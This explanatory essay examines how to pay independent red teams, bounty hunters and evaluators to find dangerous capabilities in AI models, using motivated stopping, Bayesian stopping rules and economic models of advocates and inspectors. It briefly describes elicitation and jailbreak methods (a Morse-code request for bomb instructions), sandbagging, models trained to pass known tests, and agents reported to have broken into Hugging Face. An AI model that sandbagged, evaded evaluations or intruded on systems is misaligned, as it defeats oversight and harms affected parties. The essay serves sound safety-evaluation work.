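# Rewarding independent parties for finding dangerous capabilities in AI models

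## Why the party that ends the testing shapes the result

Before releasing a large AI model, the company that trained it (the developer) tests it for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems or helping somebody make a biological weapon. The developer usually chooses the tests and decides when to stop, and it also earns money once the model is on sale. Several proposals would give part of the search to people who gain by finding something: independent evaluators who can insist that testing continue, paid red teams (people assigned to find dangerous capabilities or failures), bounty hunters, and teams that work against each other. How much these people could add depends on how little an unsuccessful search proves and what the developer stands to gain from one.

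*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a dangerous-capability evaluation usually proceeds. The testers list the ways the model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful acts, and try to get the model to do them. If it can, the developer holds back release or training until it has dealt with the risk. If it can't, the developer goes ahead on the often unstated assumption that a model that fails the proxy tasks probably lacks the dangerous capability.

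One example of what the testers are looking for is the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for such risks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model at this level as able to find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems. The model needs the right tools and access, but doesn't need a person to guide each step.

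### Getting a model to show what it can do

Most of the effort goes into capability elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. A model's first answer to a plain question is a poor guide to its abilities. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the common methods. Testers write prompts that push the model to plan or to split a task into parts. They give it tools, such as a command line or internet access. They generate many answers and keep the best one. They build a scaffold, a program that runs the model in a loop so that it can act, see the result and try again, or they have several copies criticise one another. According to AISI, research has found that the gain from such techniques is about the same as from multiplying the computing power used in training by five to twenty.

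Testers can also train the model further. In its 2024 guidelines, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recommended at least basic fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) for following instructions and using tools. A model that refuses to write an exploit may still be able to write one. METR classes a refusal on ethical grounds as a "spurious" failure, because a little fine-tuning would probably remove it.

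These methods can make a very large difference. In a second paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart recount how OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow flaws in a security benchmark. With a new scaffold from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when given several.

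Letting a model work for longer can have a similar effect. AISI's *More compute, more capability* tested recent models on long tasks with different budgets of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Models solved about 8% of the narrow cyber tasks only when the budget was 10 million tokens or more. One mock network for practising attacks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. If the success rate is still climbing when the testing stops, the score is only a lower bound. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, however, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

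### What an empty search proves

If a model breaks into the test system, testers only need to rule out a fluke or a scoring error to conclude that it has the ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have used the wrong prompt, too small a budget, or a scaffold that somebody will soon improve. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but never an upper bound. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that tests of behaviour could establish an upper bound only if the model cooperated, since a model might underperform deliberately (sandbagging).

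*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise holds that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. Its example is a system that gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code, which people discovered only after its release.

A search that finds nothing can still be useful evidence. When the worry is misuse by people, testers need to search better than attackers will, but they don't need to find the model's true limit. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that the strength of a clean result can be calculated. Suppose testers try 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public set. A model that responds harmfully to one prompt in a hundred would pass all 520 only 0.5% of the time, so a clean run is strong evidence against a failure that common. A model that does so once in a thousand prompts would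 pass 59% of the time. A clean run on a fixed list of prompts is therefore very weak evidence against the rare, catastrophic failures at issue here. A skilled search that finds nothing can be much stronger evidence, provided it is far more likely to find something in a dangerous model than in a safe one.

For example, suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a dangerous capability before testing begins. Each day of testing has a 10% chance of finding the capability if it is present, and no chance of a false positive if it is absent. After n days without a find, the probability that the capability is present is 0.9ⁿ / (1 + 0.9ⁿ) by Bayes' rule.

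| Days without a find | Chance of missing a capability that is there | Chance that the capability is there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 59% | 37% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% |
| 20 | 12% | 11% |
| 44 | 1% | 1% |

A developer who stops testing on day 5 and one who stops on day 20 can both truthfully report "not found", but the chance that the model has the capability is more than one in three in the first case and about one in nine in the second. A shorter search is also more likely to end in "not found", the result the developer wants. A developer who plans for five days has an 80% chance of finding nothing, against 56% for one who plans for 20.

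A reader who knew the number of days and the daily chance of a find could do this calculation without knowing why the developer stopped. A commenter on the 2011 LessWrong thread *SEQ RERUN: Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* made the general point that what matters is whether you know the data or only know that somebody passed a test they could end when they liked. Readers of safety reports are mostly in the second position. To estimate the 10% in the example, testers would have to run their procedure on a model known to have the capability and count how often the procedure finds it. Kaur observes that developers routinely build such reference models and almost never publish the resulting rate.

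The example also probably overstates how much a long search reveals, because it treats every day as an independent draw with the same odds. Real testers tend to try their best ideas early, so a day in the third week may well reveal less than a day in the first. In that case, 20 days without a finding would leave the probability somewhere above 11%. Kaur similarly warns that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the reply to the last, has run one trial rather than a hundred.

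### Motivated stopping

The term "motivated stopping" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* (2007), which discusses how people gather evidence in ordinary life. A house-buyer, for example, looks at one house after another and has to decide when to stop. That decision is as open to bias as any other, and a buyer with a hidden reason to like the best option so far has a hidden reason to stop looking. In the testing of AI models, motivated stopping means ending the search when the result suits the party that decides, rather than when further search is no longer worthwhile.

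Yudkowsky paired motivated stopping with motivated continuation, in which someone who dislikes what the evidence suggests keeps asking for more. His example is the statistician R. A. Fisher, a paid consultant to tobacco firms, who kept insisting that nobody had shown that smoking causes lung cancer. A tester paid for finding dangerous capabilities could fall into the same habit.

A developer that stops testing on day 5 because the result looks good need not say anything false or notice its own motive. This motivated stopping differs from fraud, such as hiding a dangerous capability or testing for five days and reporting twenty. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines safety cases, the structured arguments by which developers try to show that a system is safe, and treats writing one as a form of motivated reasoning. It raises the concern that a developer trying to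 show that its model is bad at hacking may drift towards proxy tasks that are less likely to reveal the model's hacking ability. Each choice of task can look reasonable on its own.

A team that runs out of budget stops regardless of what it has found. But the developer generally sets the budget, and it may introduce the same bias before testing begins by funding five days of work on a question that needs twenty.

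A good reason to stop testing is that more searching would cost more than it is worth. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a measure proposed by the security company Irregular, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. As the budget per attempt grows, this figure first falls because more attempts succeed, then rises when the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that have already gone wrong. A tester who stops near the low point can justify stopping whether or not they like the result.

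Yudkowsky's test was to suspect motivated stopping when someone reaches a comfortable conclusion while plenty of fast, cheap evidence is still available. Some evidence about dangerous capabilities is cheap. With a limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt at one of AISI's cyber tasks cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Costs add up over many tasks and repeats, and each further doubling of the budget brings only about the same gain as the previous one. Still, a developer that caps attempts at 2 million tokens while the success rate is visibly climbing would need to explain why it stopped there.

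One safeguard is to write down the stopping rule before anyone sees the results. Under the METR guidelines, testers keep improving their methods on a set of practice tasks until they have fixed every spurious failure and dealt with all the other major kinds of failure. If new kinds keep appearing, dealing with the five most important is enough. The testers then run the real test and declare afterwards that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team tries to prove them wrong. METR presented the guidelines as informed guesswork and had not yet used them for a full evaluation.

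A written rule leaves open whose losses to count, so it matters who decides, even if everyone is honest. Kaur derives a threshold from the harm of releasing a dangerous model relative to the harm of a needless delay. In the example above, a regulator who thinks the release is a hundred times worse than the delay should want 44 days of testing that find nothing. A developer that bears all the harm of the delay, but expects to bear only a little of the harm of the release, might put the ratio at two. By its own weighing, it would be right to stop after seven days, when the chance that the capability is present is still 32%.

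### What a clean result is worth to the developer

A developer's most immediate gain from ending testing early is meeting its release date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes internal pressure on companies' safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a launch can stay on schedule. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) goes further, claiming that developers design their evaluations to confirm that a model is ready for launch rather than to find as many failures as possible. That claim is more about incentives than the number of cases, which would be hard to count because the missing evidence would have come from tests that nobody ran.

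A clean result also spares the developer some safeguards, which can make a model less useful to customers. After OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026, the model needed stronger protections both during development and before release. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI planned to restrict the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers and warned that the safeguards might flag legitimate work by mistake. Most paying customers would therefore lose those features, and some might be annoyed by the safeguards. Developers also have their reputations to consider, since they cite their test results in safety reports and press releases as grounds for trusting the product.

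Developers also have reasons not to end testing too soon. A capability that they miss may come to light later in public, as the Morse code failure did, or lead to a lawsuit. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI after the company's agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. The suit concerns what the agents did, not a test that ended too soon, but it gives developers reason to think that an overlooked danger could get them sued.

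Developers do not always reach the conclusion that suits them. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. This is a counterexample to the cruder versions of the argument. It is weaker evidence against the more careful version, because a few days of testing had already produced strong signs of the capability. Motivated stopping distorts the result when early tests find nothing and someone has to decide whether to pay for more.

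The counterweights try to give the decision to stop testing, or the search itself, to someone with a different stake. A reward for finding gives the searcher money, reputation or influence when a dangerous capability turns up, and it has to be large enough to make another day's work worthwhile. Outside stopping authority lets someone other than the developer require that testing continue. A bounty promises in advance to pay any eligible person who delivers a specified finding. In tests with opposed teams, one team hides a capability while another looks for it. *Frontier AI Auditing* points to safety problems that AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, identified before release and that developers then addressed. Anthropic and OpenAI have recently begun to give more access to outside evaluators, whom they chose themselves. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access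 in AI safety push* reports that, under an arrangement announced on 15 October 2026, six METR employees have access to Anthropic's systems much like that of its own risk staff, and that Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their findings. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

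## What a reward for finding changes

When a developer keeps testing a model, it spends money on work whose main possible result is bad news. A finder who is rewarded for showing that a dangerous capability is present has a reason to continue when early tests find nothing, which is when the developer has the most reason to stop. But finders have costs too, so they will keep searching only while the chance of earning the reward seems to justify the cost of another day.

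### How long a reward keeps someone searching

Suppose a finder earns nothing unless it finds something. Another day of work then makes sense if

(probability that the capability is present) × (chance of finding it today if it is) × (reward) > (cost of the day).

In the earlier example, there is a 50% chance that the capability is present and a 10% chance of finding it each day if it is present. If each day of searching costs the finder $2,000, the chance of a find on the first day is 50% × 10%, or 5%, so the reward must be at least $40,000 to cover the expected cost. Each day without a find makes it less likely that the capability is present, so a larger reward is needed to justify another day's work. After n such days, the reward must be at least $20,000 × (1 + 1/0.9ⁿ).

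| Empty days so far | Chance that the capability is there | Reward needed for one more day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $40,000 |
| 5 | 37% | $53,900 |
| 10 | 26% | $77,400 |
| 14 | 19% | $107,400 |
| 20 | 11% | $184,500 |
| 43 | 1% | $1,876,000 |

With a fixed reward of $100,000, the finder would stop searching after 14 days without finding the capability, when there is still about a 19% chance that it is there. That is twice as long as the seven days that suited the developer in the earlier example, but less than a third of the 44 days that the regulator wanted. For the finder to still be searching on day 44, the reward would have to be almost $1.9 million.

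That would be an expensive way to buy 44 days of work. The finder would collect the reward about half the time, for an average payout of roughly $930,000, while its costs would average about $54,000. Even the $100,000 reward pays out about $38,600 on average for $21,700 of work. Payouts exceed costs because the reward has to be big enough to make searching worthwhile on the last and least promising day, and a finder who succeeds on the first day gets the same amount.

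Trying to save money by starting the reward low and raising it after each day without a find would give finders a reason to delay reporting. A finder who succeeds on day 3, when the reward is about $44,700, could keep quiet and collect $184,500 on day 21. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003), an economics paper on how to pay people who gather evidence, rejects rewards based on the date of a find because people would hide what they had found or put off searching until the last period.

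Long searches require even larger rewards if testers use up their best ideas early. If the daily chance of success has fallen to 5% after 14 days without a find, the reward must be about $215,000 to justify a fifteenth day.

The sponsor, who pays for the search, could avoid these problems by paying the finder $2,000 a day for as long as the search should last. This works if the sponsor can tell whether the finder is trying. Hours and computing bills are easy to check. It's much harder to check whether a finder who reports nothing tried the approach most likely to work, and a finder on a day rate earns no more for trying it.

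### Two advocates or one investigator

Economists have studied the related problem of how to get people to look for evidence on both sides of a decision when nobody can see how hard they look. Courts, for example, rely on a prosecutor and a defence lawyer who each argue for one side. In *Advocates* (1999), Dewatripont and Tirole explained why paying two such partisans can be cheaper than paying one neutral investigator. Tirole presented an early version of the argument in a 1992 lecture, *The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole, 1993).

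In the lecture, a decision-maker can choose policy A (say, more nuclear power), choose policy B (say, more coal) or keep the status quo. There may be one piece of evidence for A and another for B. If only one is found, the decision-maker chooses the policy it supports. Looking for evidence on one side costs K and succeeds with probability x.

The argument assumes that nobody can observe effort. An investigator who searched hard and found nothing looks the same as one who didn't search, so the decision-maker has to pay for some kind of result.

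It also assumes that pay depends on the decision rather than the evidence. Tirole argues that evidence is often hard to describe in a contract before anyone has found it. Clients, for example, pay lawyers for winning rather than for the quality of their arguments. He says he is overstating this, because people close to a decision will also remember who made a good case.

The last premise is that opposed findings cancel each other out. If evidence turns up for both A and B, the decision-maker keeps the status quo, just as if nobody had found anything. An investigator who gets paid when policy changes and expects to find evidence for A therefore has a reason not to look for evidence for B, because finding it could lose them the prize.

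Suppose x is 0.3 and K is 1. The advocate for A wins only if she finds evidence and her opponent doesn't, which happens with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. To make her search worthwhile, her prize has to be K/[x(1 − x)], or about 4.8. She collects it 21% of the time, so on average she receives 1, which just covers her costs. The same is true of her opponent, so the decision-maker pays an average of 2 for both searches.

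Suppose that one investigator does both jobs and receives a prize w whenever the decision is A or B. If he searches on one side only, he expects to make 0.3w − 1. If he searches on both sides, exactly one search succeeds with probability 0.42, so he expects to make 0.42w − 2. The second search therefore adds 0.12w to his expected prize and costs him 1. With Tirole's payoffs, the prize must be at least K/[x(1 − 2x)], or about 8.3, for him to search on both sides. At that prize he receives 3.5 on average for work that costs him 2, leaving him 1.5. Paying him something for the status quo wouldn't help, because he could collect that without working.

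This difference depends heavily on how easy it is to find evidence. Once x reaches one half, a second search is at least as likely to destroy a prize as to win one, and no prize is large enough to make one investigator do both searches. If x is 0.1, the two prizes are 11.1 and 12.5, and the single investigator keeps a surplus of 0.25. Splitting the job gains much less in this case because finds are rare and so seldom cancel each other.

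The difference disappears if the decision-maker can pay for evidence directly. Tirole notes that a single investigator paid K/x per piece of evidence, or about 3.3 in this example, would then do both searches.

The analysis so far applies when everyone hands over whatever they find. A single investigator who could hide evidence would be more willing to search on both sides, because he could discard one of two conflicting findings and still collect the prize. The decision-maker would get more searching but would sometimes act on half of the evidence. With advocates, one who comes across evidence for the other side has no reason to reveal it. If the other advocate finds nothing, the status quo may survive because the first hid that evidence.

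### Searching in turn

In *Advocates*, each side searches once. Beniers and colleagues give the advocates two periods, so one can find something while the other is still looking. They also let the odds of success fall after a failed search, as in the dollar example. If evidence for a given side exists with probability 0.5, and one period of searching finds existing evidence with probability 0.6, the first search succeeds with probability 0.3, as before. After a failure, the chance that the evidence exists drops to 29%, and the chance that a second search succeeds drops to 17%.

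Suppose both advocates search at the same time and the advocate for A finds evidence in the first period. The advocate for B can now at best bring the decision back to the status quo. If that earns her nothing, she will stop looking. So the decision-maker has to reward her for the status quo too, which means she sometimes gets paid when neither side has found anything. The prizes also have to be large enough to keep advocates searching in the second period, when the odds of finding evidence are poor, so they overpay anyone who succeeds in the first.

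With K again equal to 1, each advocate must receive about 5.8 for the status quo and 11.7 for winning. These prizes leave each with an average surplus of about 4.1.

It is cheaper to let one advocate finish before the other starts. The decision-maker then knows what the first has found and can set the second advocate's pay to match. If the first has found evidence, the second gets a prize for restoring the status quo. If the first has found nothing, the second gets a prize only for winning. She can't earn either prize by doing nothing. The formulas in *Sequential Advocacy* give these results for the example:

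| Arrangement | Total time | Chance that each advocate finds evidence | Average surplus for each advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at once, two periods | 2 periods | 42% | 4.1 |
| In turn, two periods each | 4 periods | 42% | 0.75 |
| In turn, one period each | 2 periods | 30% | 0 |

Searching in turn saves most of the surplus but takes twice as long. Without extra time, each side searches for only one period and finds less. The remaining surplus of 0.75 in the four-period version comes entirely from the falling odds, because a prize large enough to keep someone searching in the second period is larger than it needs to be for a find in the first.

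The decision-maker might try to save time and money by having both advocates start together and then writing new contracts after the first period. Beniers and colleagues show that this fails, because both advocates would expect the new contracts and put off their work. Hiring a third person would solve the problem. If one of the original advocates finds something in the first period, the decision-maker hires someone new, who has had no chance to delay, to search on the other side.

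### When only one side can have proof

In the economists' model, either side may find hard evidence, but in a test for dangerous capabilities, the side arguing that a capability is absent can't, because failing to find it never proves its absence. *How to consult an expert?* (Lanzi and Mathis, 2009) distinguishes hard information, which is evidence, from soft information, which is only an expert's opinion. Even a very good expert's claim that an AI model lacks a capability will usually be soft information.

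The developer's advocate can still attack a finding, for example by showing that the scoring program counted a failure as a success, that the answer had leaked into the test, or that the testers gave the model hints a real attacker wouldn't have. Some of these objections rest on hard evidence, but even if they succeed, they only make the capability unproven again, and the model may still have it. The developer can also show that its safeguards block the capability. That is a good argument about whether to release the model, but in making it the developer concedes that the model has the capability.

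This means the developer's advocate has little to do until somebody finds something, which strengthens the case for searching in turn, starting with the search for danger. Beniers and colleagues similarly argue that in a yes-or-no decision, a decision-maker who leans towards the status quo should first ask for the arguments for change, and pay someone to look for the arguments against only if the first search succeeds. They cite a model by Rotemberg and Saloner in which a firm leans towards making more of its existing product. Its sales department first looks for evidence in favour of a new one, and the production department responds only if sales finds some. If a developer will release its model unless someone shows it to be dangerous, the red team is in the position of the sales department.

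Suppose a finder's search costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.3. When it succeeds, a separate checker spends another 1 looking for a flaw and finds one in a fifth of cases. The finder is paid only if the finding survives, so to break even it needs a prize of 1/(0.3 × 0.8), or about 4.2. The checker needs a prize of 5 for each flaw. On average the sponsor pays 1.3 in total, compared with 2 for two advocates who always search, because in 70% of cases there is nothing to check.

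Keeping finding and checking separate is also still a good idea, for much the same reason as in *Advocates*. Suppose the finder had to check its own work. It would lose the prize of 4.2 if it discovered a flaw, so it would want at least 9.2 for reporting one. It would then earn more than twice as much from a flawed finding as from a sound one. A finder that cares about its reputation will do some checking anyway, but the sponsor can't count on a prize for finding to produce much of it.

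The sponsor may not have to pay the checker, because a developer already has plenty of reason to attack a finding that would delay its product, and it employs people who know the model well. This considerably changes the argument of *Advocates*, in which Dewatripont and Tirole's decision-maker has to create two partisans. A regulator who wants to know whether a model is dangerous already has the developer as one partisan and needs to pay only for the other, someone with a comparable stake in showing that the model is dangerous.

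The premise about pay holds for only some tests. A sponsor can describe certain findings in advance, such as an exploit that works against a named system, and promise a bounty for them. The bounty pays directly for evidence, so Tirole's reason for preferring two people to one no longer applies. The only reason left for a separate checker is that finders shouldn't judge their own work. Serious help in making a biological weapon is much harder to define in advance, so payment for finding it would have to depend on somebody's judgement, as it does in the economists' model.

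Opposing evidence can cancel out only if the decision-maker has a middle option, such as releasing a model with restrictions. A strong finding and a strong rebuttal might then lead to the same cautious compromise as no evidence at all. *The economics of clear advice* describes an advantage of removing that option. Competition authorities that must say whether a merger harms consumers can't hedge, so they think harder before taking a position. An evaluator who had to say whether a model has a dangerous capability might likewise search harder than one who could write "inconclusive", though a "no" would still be only as reliable as the search behind it.

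With a red team and a developer, the two sides no longer balance each other. When both of the original advocates fail, the decision-maker learns that two people looked for evidence on opposite sides and neither found any. But the developer's silence adds no information when a red team fails, so what the decision-maker learns depends entirely on how long and how well the reward kept the red team searching.

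Concealment is likely to be a bigger problem here than in the courtroom examples. Developers know their models better than anyone, and while preparing to dispute a finding they may discover that it is right, or that the capability is stronger than the finder realised. A developer arguing against the finding has no reason to disclose this. Kartik, Lee and Suen, in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, note that opposing interests help to bring out information in many settings, though not all. They add that most of this research concerns information people already have, whereas in practice people have to spend resources to get it. A finder outside the company may be unable to get it at all without access to the model.

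### Arguing over a finding

Some disputes are about what a result means. For example, if a model completes a mock attack on a computer network in three runs out of ten, the red team and the developer might interpret the same logs differently. The red team might argue that a determined attacker would succeed nearly every time, while the developer might argue that the three successes depended on features of the test.

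*Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) models this kind of contest. Each side proposes an explanation of the evidence, and a court picks the one that seems more likely to have produced it. A more extreme explanation is worth more if it wins but is less likely to win. If the court can rank the explanations perfectly, each side has to propose the most likely one, because an opponent could beat anything else.

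Real judges make mistakes. In the model, the finder's chance of winning is F^λ / (F^λ + D^λ), where F and D are the likelihoods of the evidence under the finder's and the developer's explanations. λ measures how well the judge can tell the two explanations apart. Suppose the evidence is four times as likely under the finder's explanation as under the developer's. If λ = 0, the judge is guessing and the finder wins half the time. The finder wins 80% of the time if λ = 1 and 94% of the time if λ = 2.

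When the judge makes mistakes, both sides move away from the most likely explanation. The average decision then leans towards the side whose explanation is less likely and more extreme, such as a developer that blames every success on leaked answers or a red team that treats one lucky run as proof of a general ability. The bias shrinks as the judge gets better or evidence accumulates. When the dispute is over three runs out of ten, a few hundred more runs may help more than further argument, and for many cyber tasks they would be fairly cheap.

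Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that an adversarial system always delivers a given level of justice at lower social cost than a state-run investigation. It can still turn out worse, because each side's spending depends largely on its own wealth. A small nonprofit defending its finding against one of the world's richest technology companies may be in a similar position to a poor defendant, and a reward that covers only the search will not pay for that defence.

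### Finders who already care about the answer

The calculations so far assume that finders care only about money. Some may search because they are worried about AI or would enjoy proving a large company wrong. *Partisan Advocates* (Kim, 2014) shows that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially when each argues for one side. The model also covers contracts that pay for the information itself, which matters for capability tests because a sponsor can sometimes pay for the finding directly.

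The stopping rule gives some idea of how much a sponsor could save. Suppose finding the capability is worth $50,000 to the finder even without a reward. With a $100,000 reward, the finder then stands to gain $150,000 and searches for 18 days instead of 14. Alternatively, the sponsor could offer $50,000 and still get 14 days of searching.

Someone who wants to find danger may also want to believe a weak finding, so a sponsor who hires a partisan to save money needs a better checker. *A Theory of Advocates* suggests that repeated dealings can help. In its model, a planner takes advice from a biased advocate on a series of decisions and learns over time how accurate the advice is, which gives the advocate less reason to distort it. An evaluator that tests one model after another could build a record this way. False alarms would show up fairly quickly if other people tried to repeat the findings.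 Missed capabilities could take much longer to appear, and an evaluator that stopped too early might keep a good record for years.

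## Ways to pay finders, and the errors each invites

So far, the finder has earned a single fixed prize for showing that a dangerous capability is present. A sponsor could instead pay for the finder's time, for each finding, or according to how serious the findings are. It could pay a fee and take it back if someone later shows that the finder missed a capability. Or it could plant capabilities in some of the models and pay the finder for discovering them. Finders can game all of these schemes.

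| Scheme | How the finder earns more | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | Spending less on each job | A shallow search |
| Pay per finding | Reporting more findings | Splitting one flaw into several, or collecting easy ones |
| Pay scaled to severity | Making each finding look worse | Exaggeration |
| Fee withdrawn after a miss | Leaving nothing for others to discover | Calling safe models dangerous |
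| Pay for planted capabilities | Finding the plants | Learning to recognise plants and neglecting everything else |

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. The incentives for people ranged from fixed payments and prize money to appeals to help make AI safe.

### Paying for time, findings or severity

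A fixed fee gives a finder no reason to invent a finding, but like a day rate, it also gives little reason to try hard. Some researchers accept this drawback. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) describes an experiment whose organisers chose not to pay auditors for successful detection, partly because a bonus might have encouraged bad behaviour that the organisers would have struggled to notice. They didn't measure the effect a bonus would have had.

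Paying per finding rewards effort, but someone has to decide what counts as one finding. A red team that gets a model to exploit ten similar security flaws could report this as one capability or ten.

Paying finders also becomes expensive when there is little to find. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) studies people who check an AI assistant's work and earn money for correct answers. If the assistant is nearly always right, a checker can approve everything unread and still collect almost the full amount. Under simple payment rules, the pay needed to keep checkers working grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the assistant's error rate. If errors fall from one in ten to one in a thousand, that minimum rises a hundredfold. More elaborate rules, such as a bonus for overall accuracy, may slow the growth but can't stop it. The comparison with red teams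 is loose, because they earn nothing by approving a model, but they face the same difficulty when few models have the capability they are looking for.

Scaling pay to severity makes trivial findings less attractive, but finders may still repeat an attack that works. Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025) tested a way to discourage this in a draft paper, *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*. In two online experiments, with 521 and 554 participants, they asked people to make a small language model write harassing messages. An automatic filter scored each reply for harassment. Some participants earned a bonus based only on this score. The others earned a bonus based on the score multiplied by a measure of how much the reply differed from earlier ones.

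The participants who earned more for novelty tried a wider range of messages but got less harassment out of the model, and on average they did worse even on the combined measure of harassment and novelty. The sponsor got more for each euro it spent in the first experiment, where the novelty multiplier could only reduce a bonus, but not in the second, where it could only increase one. The participants came from an online panel and spent about half an hour on the task, so professional red teams might cope better with two goals. Still, a sponsor that adds a novelty bonus may get less severe results than before.

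### Inspectors who leave themselves nothing to catch

Paying for catches can also fail because the people being inspected change their behaviour. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which a government requires AI companies to hire private inspectors.

The inspector moves first. It can do a cheap inspection, which never catches an unsafe company, or spend an extra 1 on better tools and staff, which gives it a 60% chance of catching one in the paper's main example. Two companies racing to reach the market see the inspector's choice and then decide how carefully to develop their AI systems. A company that skips safety work moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but runs a 60% risk of disaster. If caught, it must slow to half the speed of a safe company. A company can always be safe, never be safe, or be safe only when it faces a thorough inspector.

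The government has 1.2 to spend on the inspector for each company. Under a "bounty" incentive, it pays only if the inspector catches an unsafe company. Under a "vigilant" incentive, it pays every inspector, but takes the money back if it discovers that the inspector let an unsafe company through. The paper's formulas give these profits for the inspector:

| What the companies do | Bounty, thorough | Bounty, cheap | Vigilant, thorough | Vigilant, cheap |
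|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under thorough inspection | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most. In the cases that interest Bova and colleagues, companies gain by skipping safety work under a less thorough inspector but not under a thorough one, so they adapt to whichever they face. An inspector working for bounties can foresee that if it spends 1 on being thorough, the companies will do the safety work and it will catch nobody. It also catches nobody if it doesn't invest, so it saves the money, and the companies skip the safety work.

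With a bounty of 1.2, thorough inspection loses money even when every company is unsafe, because a 60% chance of 1.2 is worth only 0.72 on average. A bounty of 2 would fix that, but no bounty can change the −1 in the last row. The vigilant incentive works because the government pays a thorough inspector who finds nothing, provided there was nothing to find.

Bova and colleagues then simulate 50 inspectors and 50 companies that copy their more successful peers. With bounties, almost all inspectors end up cursory and the companies end up unsafe. Vigilant incentives produce many thorough inspectors, but some are still cursory. If companies become safe out of habit, a cursory inspector earns 1.2 and a thorough one earns 0.2. Inspectors then become less thorough, and unsafe companies return.

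The result holds only if companies can see an inspector's investment before they act and thorough inspection is good enough to deter them. The government must also be able to discover misses on its own, which is difficult if it hires inspectors because it can't do the inspecting itself. The model compares a pure bounty with a refundable fee, so it doesn't show how well a modest retainer plus a bounty would work.

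If companies can't see the inspector's effort in advance, bounties may not collapse completely. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analyse a related game for training language models, in which one model answers questions and another decides whether to audit the answers. Suppose the auditor gains 10 for catching a bad answer, loses 1 for each audit and loses a further 2 for a false alarm. The two sides balance when a quarter of the answers are bad, because with fewer bad answers auditing wouldn't be worthwhile. Doubling the penalty for a bad answer leaves that share unchanged and halves the rate of auditing. The auditor still has something to catch, but only because bad answers remain common. Agarwal and colleagues add that this balance is generally unstable, and they propose adjusting the rewards as behaviour changes.

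### Can a developer choose what its model is capable of?

The companies in *Both Eyes Open* choose how they behave, but a developer has much less choice about its model's capabilities. A model that is very good at programming may also be very good at finding security flaws. The developer could leave some material out of the training data, but it can't easily remove a dangerous skill that depends on the same abilities as a useful one. A finder who tests a finished model can therefore expect to find dangerous capabilities even if the developer knew in advance exactly how thorough the testing would be.

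A developer that expects a thorough evaluator to expose a dangerous capability may choose to look for it and disclose it first. Early disclosure is at least as good for the public as a find by an outsider, but a bounty pays the evaluator nothing for prompting it. After OpenAI's announcement about Astra's cyber capabilities, for example, no outsider could have claimed a bounty for the same discovery.

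So the argument applies to concealment and careless testing, but not to the capabilities themselves. It gives sponsors a reason to pay evaluators something for being ready to search, even in years when they find little that the developer hasn't already reported. Because new AI models keep arriving, bounty hunters should have work for longer than the inspectors in the theoretical model, but an evaluator that stops investing in its methods will soon be testing for the capabilities of older models.

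A developer that knows which tests the evaluator uses could also adapt by training its AI model to refuse those particular tasks. The evaluator's visible investment, which deters companies in the theoretical model, would then help the developer pass the tests.

### Taking the fee back after a miss

A refundable fee rewards a thorough search whether or not the model has the dangerous capability. It works only if somebody later discovers the capabilities that the finder missed. Everyone will know about a miss if an attacker uses the capability in public, but many misses may come to light years later or never.

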